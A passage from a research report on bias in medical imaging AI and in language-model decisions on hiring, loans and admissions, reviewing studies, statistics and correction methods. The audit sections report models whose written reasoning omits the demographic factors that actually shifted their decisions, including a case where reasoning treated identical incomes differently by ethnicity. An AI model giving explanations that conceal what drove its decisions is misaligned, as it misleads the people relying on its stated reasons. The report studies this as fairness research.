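Glocker and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding about underdiagnosis, which means labelling ill patients as healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, had found that chest X-ray models made this mistake more often with Black and female patients.

The same pattern appeared in Glocker and colleagues' own models. At a single cut-off that wrongly labelled 20% of ill patients "no finding", the rate among ill Black patients was 3 percentage points higher in CheXpert and 5 points higher in MIMIC. But the groups also differed in other ways. In CheXpert, for example, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other racial groups. Glocker and colleagues therefore built new test sets by resampling patients so that the racial groups had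 equal size, similar ages and the same disease rates.

On these test sets, the gap for "no finding" almost disappeared. The gap for fluid around the lungs remained, and in CheXpert the model was worse at detecting fluid in Black patients. Resampling can therefore distinguish gaps due to the make-up of the test set from gaps that need another explanation.

It cannot show that the first kind is harmless. At a given cut-off, the underdiagnosis rate depends only on patients who are ill, so equalising disease rates should not change it much. The adjustment for age probably mattered more. If the model tends to classify younger people as healthy, and Black patients are younger, it will still miss more ill Black patients in the hospital's real population.

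Glocker and colleagues found that AUCs were mostly similar across groups even when error rates differed. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports the same pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, no model had a significant average difference in AUC by race or sex, but 114 had a significant racial difference in false positive rates at a shared cut-off. After they also accounted for age and the angle of the X-ray, 88 still did. The study could have missed small differences in AUC. If the models do rank patients equally well in each group, separate cut-offs could close the gaps in false positive rates without retraining, but the hospital would have to use race explicitly.

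### Inspecting the representation

To find out whether their models used race, Glocker and colleagues reduced each model's representation to its main directions of variation. In the disease model, the first direction separated ill patients from healthy ones. Race and sex showed no visible pattern along this direction, but age did.

A network trained to predict disease, sex and race together encoded sex and race much more strongly, but mostly along different directions from disease, and it was no better at detecting disease. This suggests that race and sex added little to the diagnosis. Statistical tests did find some associations, including one between being Black and the score for fluid around the lungs.

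Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they say their method may miss weak dependence. A stronger test would change how much a model encodes an attribute and measure the effect on its decisions.

### The shortcut test

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, designed such a test. It has four steps.

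1. Give a disease network a second output that predicts age from the same internal representation.
2. Train many copies. In some, the age output pushes the representation to encode age more strongly. In others, the push is reversed, as in adversarial removal.
3. Freeze each representation and measure how accurately a new final layer can predict age from it.
4. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

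Their main measure of unfairness was how much true and false positive rates changed with age. For race, they used equalized odds. They trained 125 models for each task and checked the test by making two more datasets, one in which age and disease were more strongly correlated and one in which they were balanced. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair.

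| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, stronger correlation | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

Models trained on balanced data were fairer than those trained on the original data, with almost the same AUC (0.883 compared with 0.882). Balancing did not achieve this by removing information about age. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the balanced data with models trained on more strongly correlated data, all of which could predict age to within about nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in the others, so two models can encode age equally well but differ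 greatly in how much it affects their decisions.

The acne model was also unfair, with performance varying by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no consistent effect on the unfairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut caused it. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Only the X-ray result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

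Because the test intervenes on the representation, it gives better evidence than a probe does that the model uses an attribute. But the intervention may also remove signs of disease, and reducing the encoding of age lowered accuracy in the original data. Brown and colleagues call an attribute's effect a shortcut if it worsens fairness without "considerably" improving performance, so the test also depends on users' judgement of how much improvement is considerable.

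### Fairness at one hospital and elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a much larger scale, using six chest X-ray datasets plus photographs of skin and of the retina. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC alone, covering four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds.

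The study behind the preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) measured unfairness mainly by differences in underdiagnosis. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups on chest X-rays. The preprint reports a gap of 43 points between age groups for retinal disease, but less than 2 points for skin images.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. In the five combinations of task and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' findings. Among models trained on the same biased data, those that encode age more strongly may also use it more, but comparing the amount of encoding across datasets does not show which models use age more. The correlation is weaker evidence of use than the shortcut test, because different settings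 and training methods can change other things about a model.

Several corrections worked when the test images came from the same hospital data as the training images. For detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap with a similar AUC. Resampling reduced gaps only in some cases. The preprint describes resampling as equalising group sizes, so it may not have made disease and attribute independent.

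A gap in error rates at one cut-off can shrink without predictions becoming more accurate for any group, so the success of adversarial removal is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that it never improved accuracy on unaltered medical data. Yang and colleagues also found that, for the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

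Fairness also transferred poorly to other hospitals, although overall AUC transferred well. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, fairness on MIMIC and fairness on the other datasets were negatively correlated in five and only weakly correlated in three more. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple identity:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error.

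Correcting a model on its training dataset reduces the gap between groups on that dataset, but not the gap that arises when their error rates change by different amounts on new data. In one example, a model trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed men and women there at almost equal rates. On MIMIC, the underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

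A hospital that wants to share a model must choose one without knowing how its errors will change at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the original hospital's data, and tested them in 42 external settings. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one that was fairest at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of that information gave the smallest average gap.

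This is some of the best evidence for removing group information, but it is less certain than the published p-values make it look. One p-value is about 10⁻⁹³, which is far too small for a comparison of 42 settings. The calculation seems to have treated 1,000 random resamples of the results as independent observations. The result is also an average, so the same choice may not be best for a particular hospital.

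### When the hospital is the shortcut

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that training on data from several hospitals can create a new shortcut, even though it might be expected to prepare a model better for new places. They trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, added a second dataset, and tested on both. Four datasets and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. For each, they measured accuracy in the group where the model did worst, out of four groups defined by hospital and diagnosis.

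Adding the second dataset lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. This is apparently because diseases are not equally common in the two datasets. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images but 1.3% of NIH images. In the combined data, an image's source therefore helps predict the diagnosis, although it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are ill.

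Networks can easily detect where an image came from. Compton and colleagues could tell some pairs of datasets apart almost perfectly from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who fitted the shortcut and fell for those who did not, as expected if the model had used it. Features other than the hospital can also act as shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner predicted hip fractures and networks relied on rulers or chest drains.

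Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the dataset where the disease was rarer, until it was equally common in both.

| Effect of adding the second dataset | Comparisons | Effect of balancing the combined data |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 47 | Better than unbalanced in 45, but better than one hospital alone in only 33 |
| Better | 61 | Worse than unbalanced in 26 |

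Some of the failures probably come from losing data. When the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, training on the balanced combination did worse than training on a single hospital's data in 16% of comparisons, instead of 27%. They also note that although balancing makes disease and hospital independent overall, the two can still be related among patients with similar images. This theoretical limit resembles the problem of entangled features.

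Balancing may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. Discarding healthy patients makes a model diagnose the disease more often, and this alone could raise accuracy among ill patients.

### Medical foundation models

Hospitals increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images for use in many tasks. A hospital can freeze this network and train only a small classifier on its output. The frozen network may contain a lot of demographic information that the hospital did not ask for.

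Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested several ways of adapting the foundation model RAD-DINO to detect eight conditions in MIMIC. Classifiers that used only its early layers encoded race least strongly, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. Yet the early layers produced some of the largest performance differences between groups. Yang and colleagues' advice to choose the model with the least demographic information may therefore not carry over to comparisons between layers or designs, although Gupta and colleagues tested only one foundation model on one dataset.

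Removing information from a frozen network's output is a more direct test. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed whatever a linear classifier could use to predict age, sex or race. They then trained new disease classifiers on CheXpert and measured how much more often the classifiers underdiagnosed certain patients than patients in the largest group.

| Underdiagnosis gap, before / after removal | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
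|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 16.7 / 5.4 points | 13.6 / 10.1 points |
| Black patients compared with white patients | 9.5 / 4.4 points | 10.6 / 9.6 points |

The AUC for disease fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The reduction for young patients was consistent across three training runs, but the confidence interval for the change in BiomedCLIP's racial gap included zero. BiomedCLIP went from underdiagnosing patients aged 80 and over slightly less often than the largest group to underdiagnosing them slightly more often. A nonlinear classifier could still recover sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. This fits Parikh and colleagues' suspicion that methods for removing group information often help without fully removing it.

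If removing age and sex makes a model less accurate, there are two possible reasons. The model may have used them to guess who was ill, or the disease may change an image in some of the same ways as ageing, as when glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy patient of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. This is a strict form of joint balancing. If the model had only been guessing from age and sex, removing them after this pairing should no longer reduce its accuracy.

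Sharma tested six foundation models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model and task. Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUC in every combination, by 0.008 to 0.090. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss Sharma considers detectable. For two tasks, matching on age alone left a small loss that disappeared after matching on sex as well. Sharma concludes that all the losses seen before matching came from demographic shortcuts.

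However, the test may miss a real overlap. When Sharma added one to the retinal features, the loss before matching grew from 0.022 to 0.081, but the matched test detected an excess loss of only 0.004. The test also counts any use of demographic differences in disease rates as a shortcut. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 20% of men and 2% of women, a model that used sex to estimate risk would fail the test, even if those rates were correct and doctors wanted the model to use them.

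Further training on a hospital's own data does not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma fine-tuned one of the retinal models on a small dataset in which the healthy patients were younger than those with glaucoma. The model's AUC did not change, but among people with healthy eyes, its glaucoma score was associated with age nearly twice as strongly as before fine-tuning.

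## Audits of language models: decisions, stated reasons and internal states

Without looking inside a language model, researchers can test whether its decisions on written applications depend on a group attribute. They can change the applicant's name and leave every qualification the same, which comes close to changing only the attribute. In a chest X-ray, by contrast, nobody can change the patient's race without changing anything else in the image.

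### The matched-pair audit

In a matched-pair audit, a model judges two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a name, a college or a sentence. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in total. Each model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

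Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap between groups. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could easily be due to chance. With b and c as the two counts, it computes

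χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which is about 186 here. If the name made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time.

Like any test that randomises names, the audit measures only the direct effect of a signal of race on the decision, not the indirect effects of race through schooling and career. It also cannot detect unequal accuracy, because fictitious candidates have no job performance to compare with the decisions. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so the audit measures the response to everything the name suggests.

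### Realistic prompts

Early audits of language models found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. They used 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averages over the four.

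Karvonen and Marks tested four open-weight models, which had racial gaps of about two points or less with a simple prompt. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

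Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing them made little difference. The gaps were in the same direction with details from General Motors and from Palantir, a data analysis company.

A model can also infer race from a résumé without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college signals more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal directions for race, which they had found using unrelated text. This suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

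Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases. An employer who read one explanation at a time would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

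These prompts were still simpler than real hiring. Most had no detailed job description, and all the résumés came from one field. The experiment shows that a model that appears unbiased with a simple prompt may not appear so with a realistic one, but it gives no estimate of the gap at any employer.

### Searching for factors the model does not mention

An auditor who tests only for race and gender bias will miss biases based on other factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for "unverbalized biases", factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but are not cited in its reasoning.

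Take some concept, such as belonging to a minority religion, and write two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without it. Let D⁺ be the set of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the concept, and D⁻ the set in which it accepts only the other version. The concept is an unverbalized bias if

1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test; and
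2. the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs in D⁺ and D⁻ together.

Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it, but calling it irrelevant does.

The search runs as follows.

1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests concepts that might sway a biased judge. It does not see the decisions of the model under test.
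2. A second language model writes the two versions of each application, and a third discards concepts whose versions differ in other ways too. This removed 42% of the suggestions.
3. The tested model judges the original applications. The search drops any concept that it already cites in more than 30% of its answers.
4. The tested model judges the paired versions in batches of growing size. After each batch, the search drops concepts that the model cites too often in flipped pairs or that are very unlikely to reach significance.

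If 100 concepts with no effect were each tested at the usual 5% significance level, about five would appear to have one. To limit these false positives, Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested. They tested 30 to 190 concepts per model, so each concept had to be significant at a level between about 0.03% and 0.16%.

The audit tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and found 52 unverbalized biases with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Many of the 52 are variants of one idea, such as changing a pronoun or a first name, so they are not all separate findings. The table shows six of them.

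| Model and task | Version favoured | Effect on acceptance | Cited in flipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
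| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

The religion result came from adding one sentence about the applicant's faith. In one pair of applications, Claude treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version but decided in the other that good credit outweighed them. In a pair from the ethnicity test, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the figure implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud, but it called the income strong and approved the loan when he was described as African American.

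Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Few people would defend basing loan decisions on religion, but some employers have good reason to value Spanish. In a small follow-up on 200 applications per model, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, though none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

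The list also leaves out factors that a model's answers openly discuss, however large their effect. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the list excludes it because 79% of the model's answers cited it.

### How much rests on the 30% threshold

The list depends on the choice of a 30% limit. All six examples in the table would pass a limit of 15%, and three would pass a limit of 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues report that most concepts are cited either rarely or very often, so moderate changes to the limit make little difference.

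The citation rate covers every flipped pair, but the tested models answered with some randomness, so some decisions would have flipped without any change to the application. A different limit would not fix this. The published p-value for the religion result implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, of which about 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 the majority, a net effect of only about 90 pairs. At a citation rate of 12.4%, the model cited religion in about 43 pairs. If all of these were among the 90, it would have cited religion in nearly half of the cases that make up the effect.

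That assumption is extreme, but it shows that 12.4% could understate how often the model mentioned religion when religion mattered. The ethnicity result does not have this problem. The same calculation gives about 118 flips in one direction and 29 in the other, and the model cited ethnicity in only two or three of them.

Errors by the language model that checks for citations mostly have the opposite effect and make the search miss hidden biases. The checker agreed with human readers in 84% of cases, and when it was wrong, it tended to report citations that they did not find. To test the whole search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias and either hide it or state it. The search correctly flagged none of the 40 stated biases and found 34 of the 40 hidden ones. It missed the other six because the checker wrongly classified them as cited.

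Nearly half of the concepts for which the search produced no finding had already failed the check on the original applications, so nobody tested whether they affected decisions. In university admissions, that check removed about 80% of the concepts. The check also removes cases in which a model calls an attribute irrelevant and then lets it affect the decision, although such a statement would mislead a reader more than not mentioning the attribute at all.

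Models are hard to compare by this measure, as Grok 4.1 Fast shows. It had no unverbalized biases in admissions and mentioned demographic facts far more freely than the other models. It mentioned one concept related to race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But of 30 concepts that were unverbalized biases in other models, 27 were not in Grok, only 10 of them because Grok mentioned the concept openly. The other 17 had no significant effect.

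### Biased reasoning and biased answers

*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied whether answers that rely on stereotypes follow from reasoning that contains them, using five small open-weight models and the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something, such as commit a crime. In half of the questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should decline to choose. In the other half it does, and the model should follow the text even where it contradicts a stereotype.

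A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or not. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every type of bias. It was moderate for age, nationality and socioeconomic status, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.56.

Measurement error probably explains part of the shortfall. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that were wrong for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Llama's labels must also contain errors. Both problems would weaken the correlation even if biased reasoning always led to biased answers.

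They also inserted reasoning into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning that a model had written earlier generally improved its answers, and biased reasoning made them worse. So the written reasoning can affect the answer, even though it does not include everything that affects the answer. Checking the reasoning for stereotypes will catch some biased decisions, but not those in which the model weighs the same debts differently.

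### When identity is implied

BBQ names its groups explicitly, as in "a gay man" or "a Muslim person", and models may have learned to be careful when they see such phrases. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (Wagh and Srivastava, 2025) introduces ImplicitBBQ, a version that replaces these labels with hints. A gay man becomes Paul, "who attended with his husband", and a Muslim person becomes a man named Mohammed. ImplicitBBQ has 32,637 questions in six categories. The table compares GPT-4o's results on the two versions. The last column shows how often the model correctly declined to choose when the text did not answer the question.

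| Category | Accuracy, named / implied | Correctly declined, named / implied |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 95.0% / 87.8% | 94% / 89% |
| Race or ethnicity | 96.8% / 90.7% | 95% / 84% |
| Race and socioeconomic status | 96.4% / 91.9% | 93% / 86% |
| Gender | 98.1% / 93.9% | 98% / 90% |
| Socioeconomic status | 88.8% / 90.2% | 84% / 88% |
| Religion | 86.9% / 89.3% | 83% / 84% |

Accuracy fell in four categories, by up to 7.2 points, and rose slightly in two. Wagh and Srivastava conclude that GPT-4o's fairness depends on obvious labels. In this report's terms, the label would be a shortcut feature that makes the model cautious without any judgement about whether the text supports an answer.

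The gender result suggests another explanation for part of the drop. Some of the new gender questions replace "a man and a woman" with neutral names such as Taylor and Morgan. A model cannot apply a gender stereotype to people whose gender it does not know, yet it declined to answer less often. Other rewrites add clues, such as turning a Hispanic truck driver and a Hispanic physics teacher into one woman in a work uniform and another with textbooks. The model has to guess which of them receives government benefits, and a wrong guess may come from the uniform. A language model wrote all the new questions, and the two researchers checked about 40% of them.

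*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another audit, by Tonneau and colleagues, in which both the size and the direction of the measured bias also depended on the choice of cue. Across 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

### Audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues included models released between May 2023 and April 2026, and the table shows six of them. A positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates.

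| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 points | −0.03 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 points | +0.11 points |

GPT-3.5 favoured white and male candidates, as human employers have done in field experiments. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male candidates. Most slightly favoured Black and female candidates, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination first overshot and then improved, and Arcuschin and colleagues also consider overcorrection a possible explanation. If so, the models learned the unwanted association from corrective training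 rather than from records of past hiring. Neither study has direct evidence for this, and GPT-3.5, from 2023, is the only older model in the comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients. They rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the interview rates for Black-named and white-named candidates differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

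Their results also show a problem with ranking identical applications side by side. When four candidates differed only in name, the models always ranked them as equal. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't show that the models take special care about race. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of different quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of cases and still showed no significant preference by race. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which is roughly equal to or larger than any demographic effect in the rankings.

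The tests that found no difference could have missed a small one. The hiring rankings could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black-named candidates, but the limits were 0.132 places for credit and 0.232 for emergency patients. Each area had only 12 basic profiles. The prompts were also short and lacked the company details that brought gaps back in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, so newer models might still show a gap in realistic use.

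Other audits find a gap in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. However, the male and female versions differed in more than the name, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. A smaller experiment varied such words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised salaries in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles, while a male name, title and pronouns raised them significantly in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

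Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job advertisements. Six small models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the advertisement used words such as "competitive", and less strongly to non-white candidates when it stressed cultural fit. These prompts explicitly labelled the candidate's gender or race, and a follow-up test identified that label as the main cause.

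The direction of bias in recent models therefore varies by task. A model may favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting pay, so it is risky to correct a model by pushing its decisions in one fixed direction.

### Internal differences behind equal decisions

A model that treats two groups equally may still represent them differently. In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for such differences in models making mortgage decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, had to approve or deny each application with a single letter.

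The model approved 27.27% of the applications in one group and 27.13% in the other. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. An ordinary audit would compare only these decisions and find nothing wrong.

Gemma 3 12B processes text in 48 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded this list at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its decision. For each layer l they computed the average difference

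μˡ = average of (hˡ for the Black name − hˡ for the white name),

where h is the list of numbers for one application. The length of μ rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

Much of this growth may be less important than it looks, because the difference grew only about as fast as the whole representation between layers 24 and 46. It was about 1% of the representation's size at both layers. As with the chest X-ray models, a difference in the representation also does not show that the model uses it.

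Tripathy and Buckmann therefore tested whether the difference could affect decisions. They took 100 pairs of applications and added a multiple of μ to the internal state at one layer:

new h = h + α · μ, with α as high as 40.

Researchers call this steering. The model had approved 32 of the applications with white names. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered these towards the Black average in layers 18 to 24 at the highest strength, nearly all the approvals became denials. Steering approved applications with Black names towards the white average had much less effect, and so did attempts to turn denials into approvals.

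### What strong steering proves

Replacing a white name with a Black one changes the internal state by μ on average, so the original audit already tested a strength of 1, and decisions barely changed. At layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the whole representation, which no change of name would do. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to this direction when it is greatly amplified, but not that it affects decisions in normal use.

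In another test, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from the late layers and added it at layer 24. A strength of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They conclude that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision, not just accumulated noise. But μ is much longer in the late layers than at layer 24, so the same multiplier makes a much larger change to the activations, which could explain at least part of the greater effect.

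The difference between adding and subtracting the direction also need not reflect an attitude to race. Any direction that pushes the model towards denial will reverse approvals when added and leave them unchanged when subtracted. Subtracting it should turn some denials into approvals, but it may not if most denied applicants are far from the cut-off. In Qwen2.5, a second model, steering worked best on applications with Black names instead. In a third, Llama 3.1, steering produced no reliable reversals, and strong steering often stopped the model from giving either of the two permitted answers.

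Tripathy and Buckmann ran placebo tests to check whether any two sets of names would give similar results. They repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names were typically white or both typically Black. The average difference was much smaller, and adding it reversed far fewer approvals. So the original difference is systematic and does not come merely from replacing one name with another.

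However, the placebos do not show that the direction is special. Differences between random names from the same group mostly cancel out in the average, so μ is short, and multiplying it by 40 still gives a weaker push than the racial direction does. A fairer comparison would use placebo directions of the same length as the racial one. The placebos also cannot separate race from social class or anything else that differs between the two sets of 15 names. Tripathy and Buckmann searched the model for individual features related to race using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into simpler parts, and found none.

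Steering also did not predict which group the model would favour in hiring. Steering Gemma 3 12B towards Black names led it to deny mortgages. But Karvonen and Marks tested the same model on hiring and found that when realistic details produced a racial gap, the model favoured Black candidates.

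## Attempts to correct language models and image-text models

Telling a language model not to discriminate is the easiest correction, but Karvonen and Marks found that it stopped working once prompts resembled those a real employer would use. Developers can also change the training data, the training objective or the model's internal state while it runs.

### Swapping group terms in the training text

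The most common change to text data is counterfactual data augmentation. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that copies each sentence containing a word from a list of group terms and swaps the terms in the copy. For example, it copies "He is an engineer" and changes the copy to "She is an engineer". *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants. The table shows how each would change an imaginary collection in which 90 sentences about engineers use "he" and 10 use "she".

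| Variant | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 10 |
| Two-sided (originals and swapped copies) | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided (swapped copies only) | 10 | 90 |
| Substitution (swap a random half, keep no duplicates) | about 50 | about 50 |

The two-sided variant is a stronger form of joint balancing. It makes the pronoun independent of everything else in the sentence, not only the occupation, and it creates missing examples instead of repeating rare ones. The one-sided variant reverses the correlation, which may offset what a model learned earlier but could create the opposite stereotype if taken too far.

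Swapping changes only the words, not the things that a person's sex would have affected, so the copies are not counterfactuals in the sense of counterfactual fairness. For example, "she took maternity leave" becomes "he took maternity leave". Swapping also leaves in place associations carried by words missing from the list, such as first names.

Parihar and colleagues explain that swapped text, with odd sentences like these, differs from the text a model first learned from, so further training on it makes the model worse at ordinary language. To prevent this, they have a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context, and they then discard the rewrites for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning is highest. They report that this reduced gender bias more than plain swapping and preserved language ability in five small models, the newest of which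 was Llama 3.2 1B. However, the larger model has its own stereotypes and could reintroduce them in the context it adds.

Simply swapping pronouns can work well on a narrow task. In a classification experiment in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), adding pronoun-swapped copies reduced the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 points to 0.7. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 95.6%. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes the copies, left a gap of 1.9 points.

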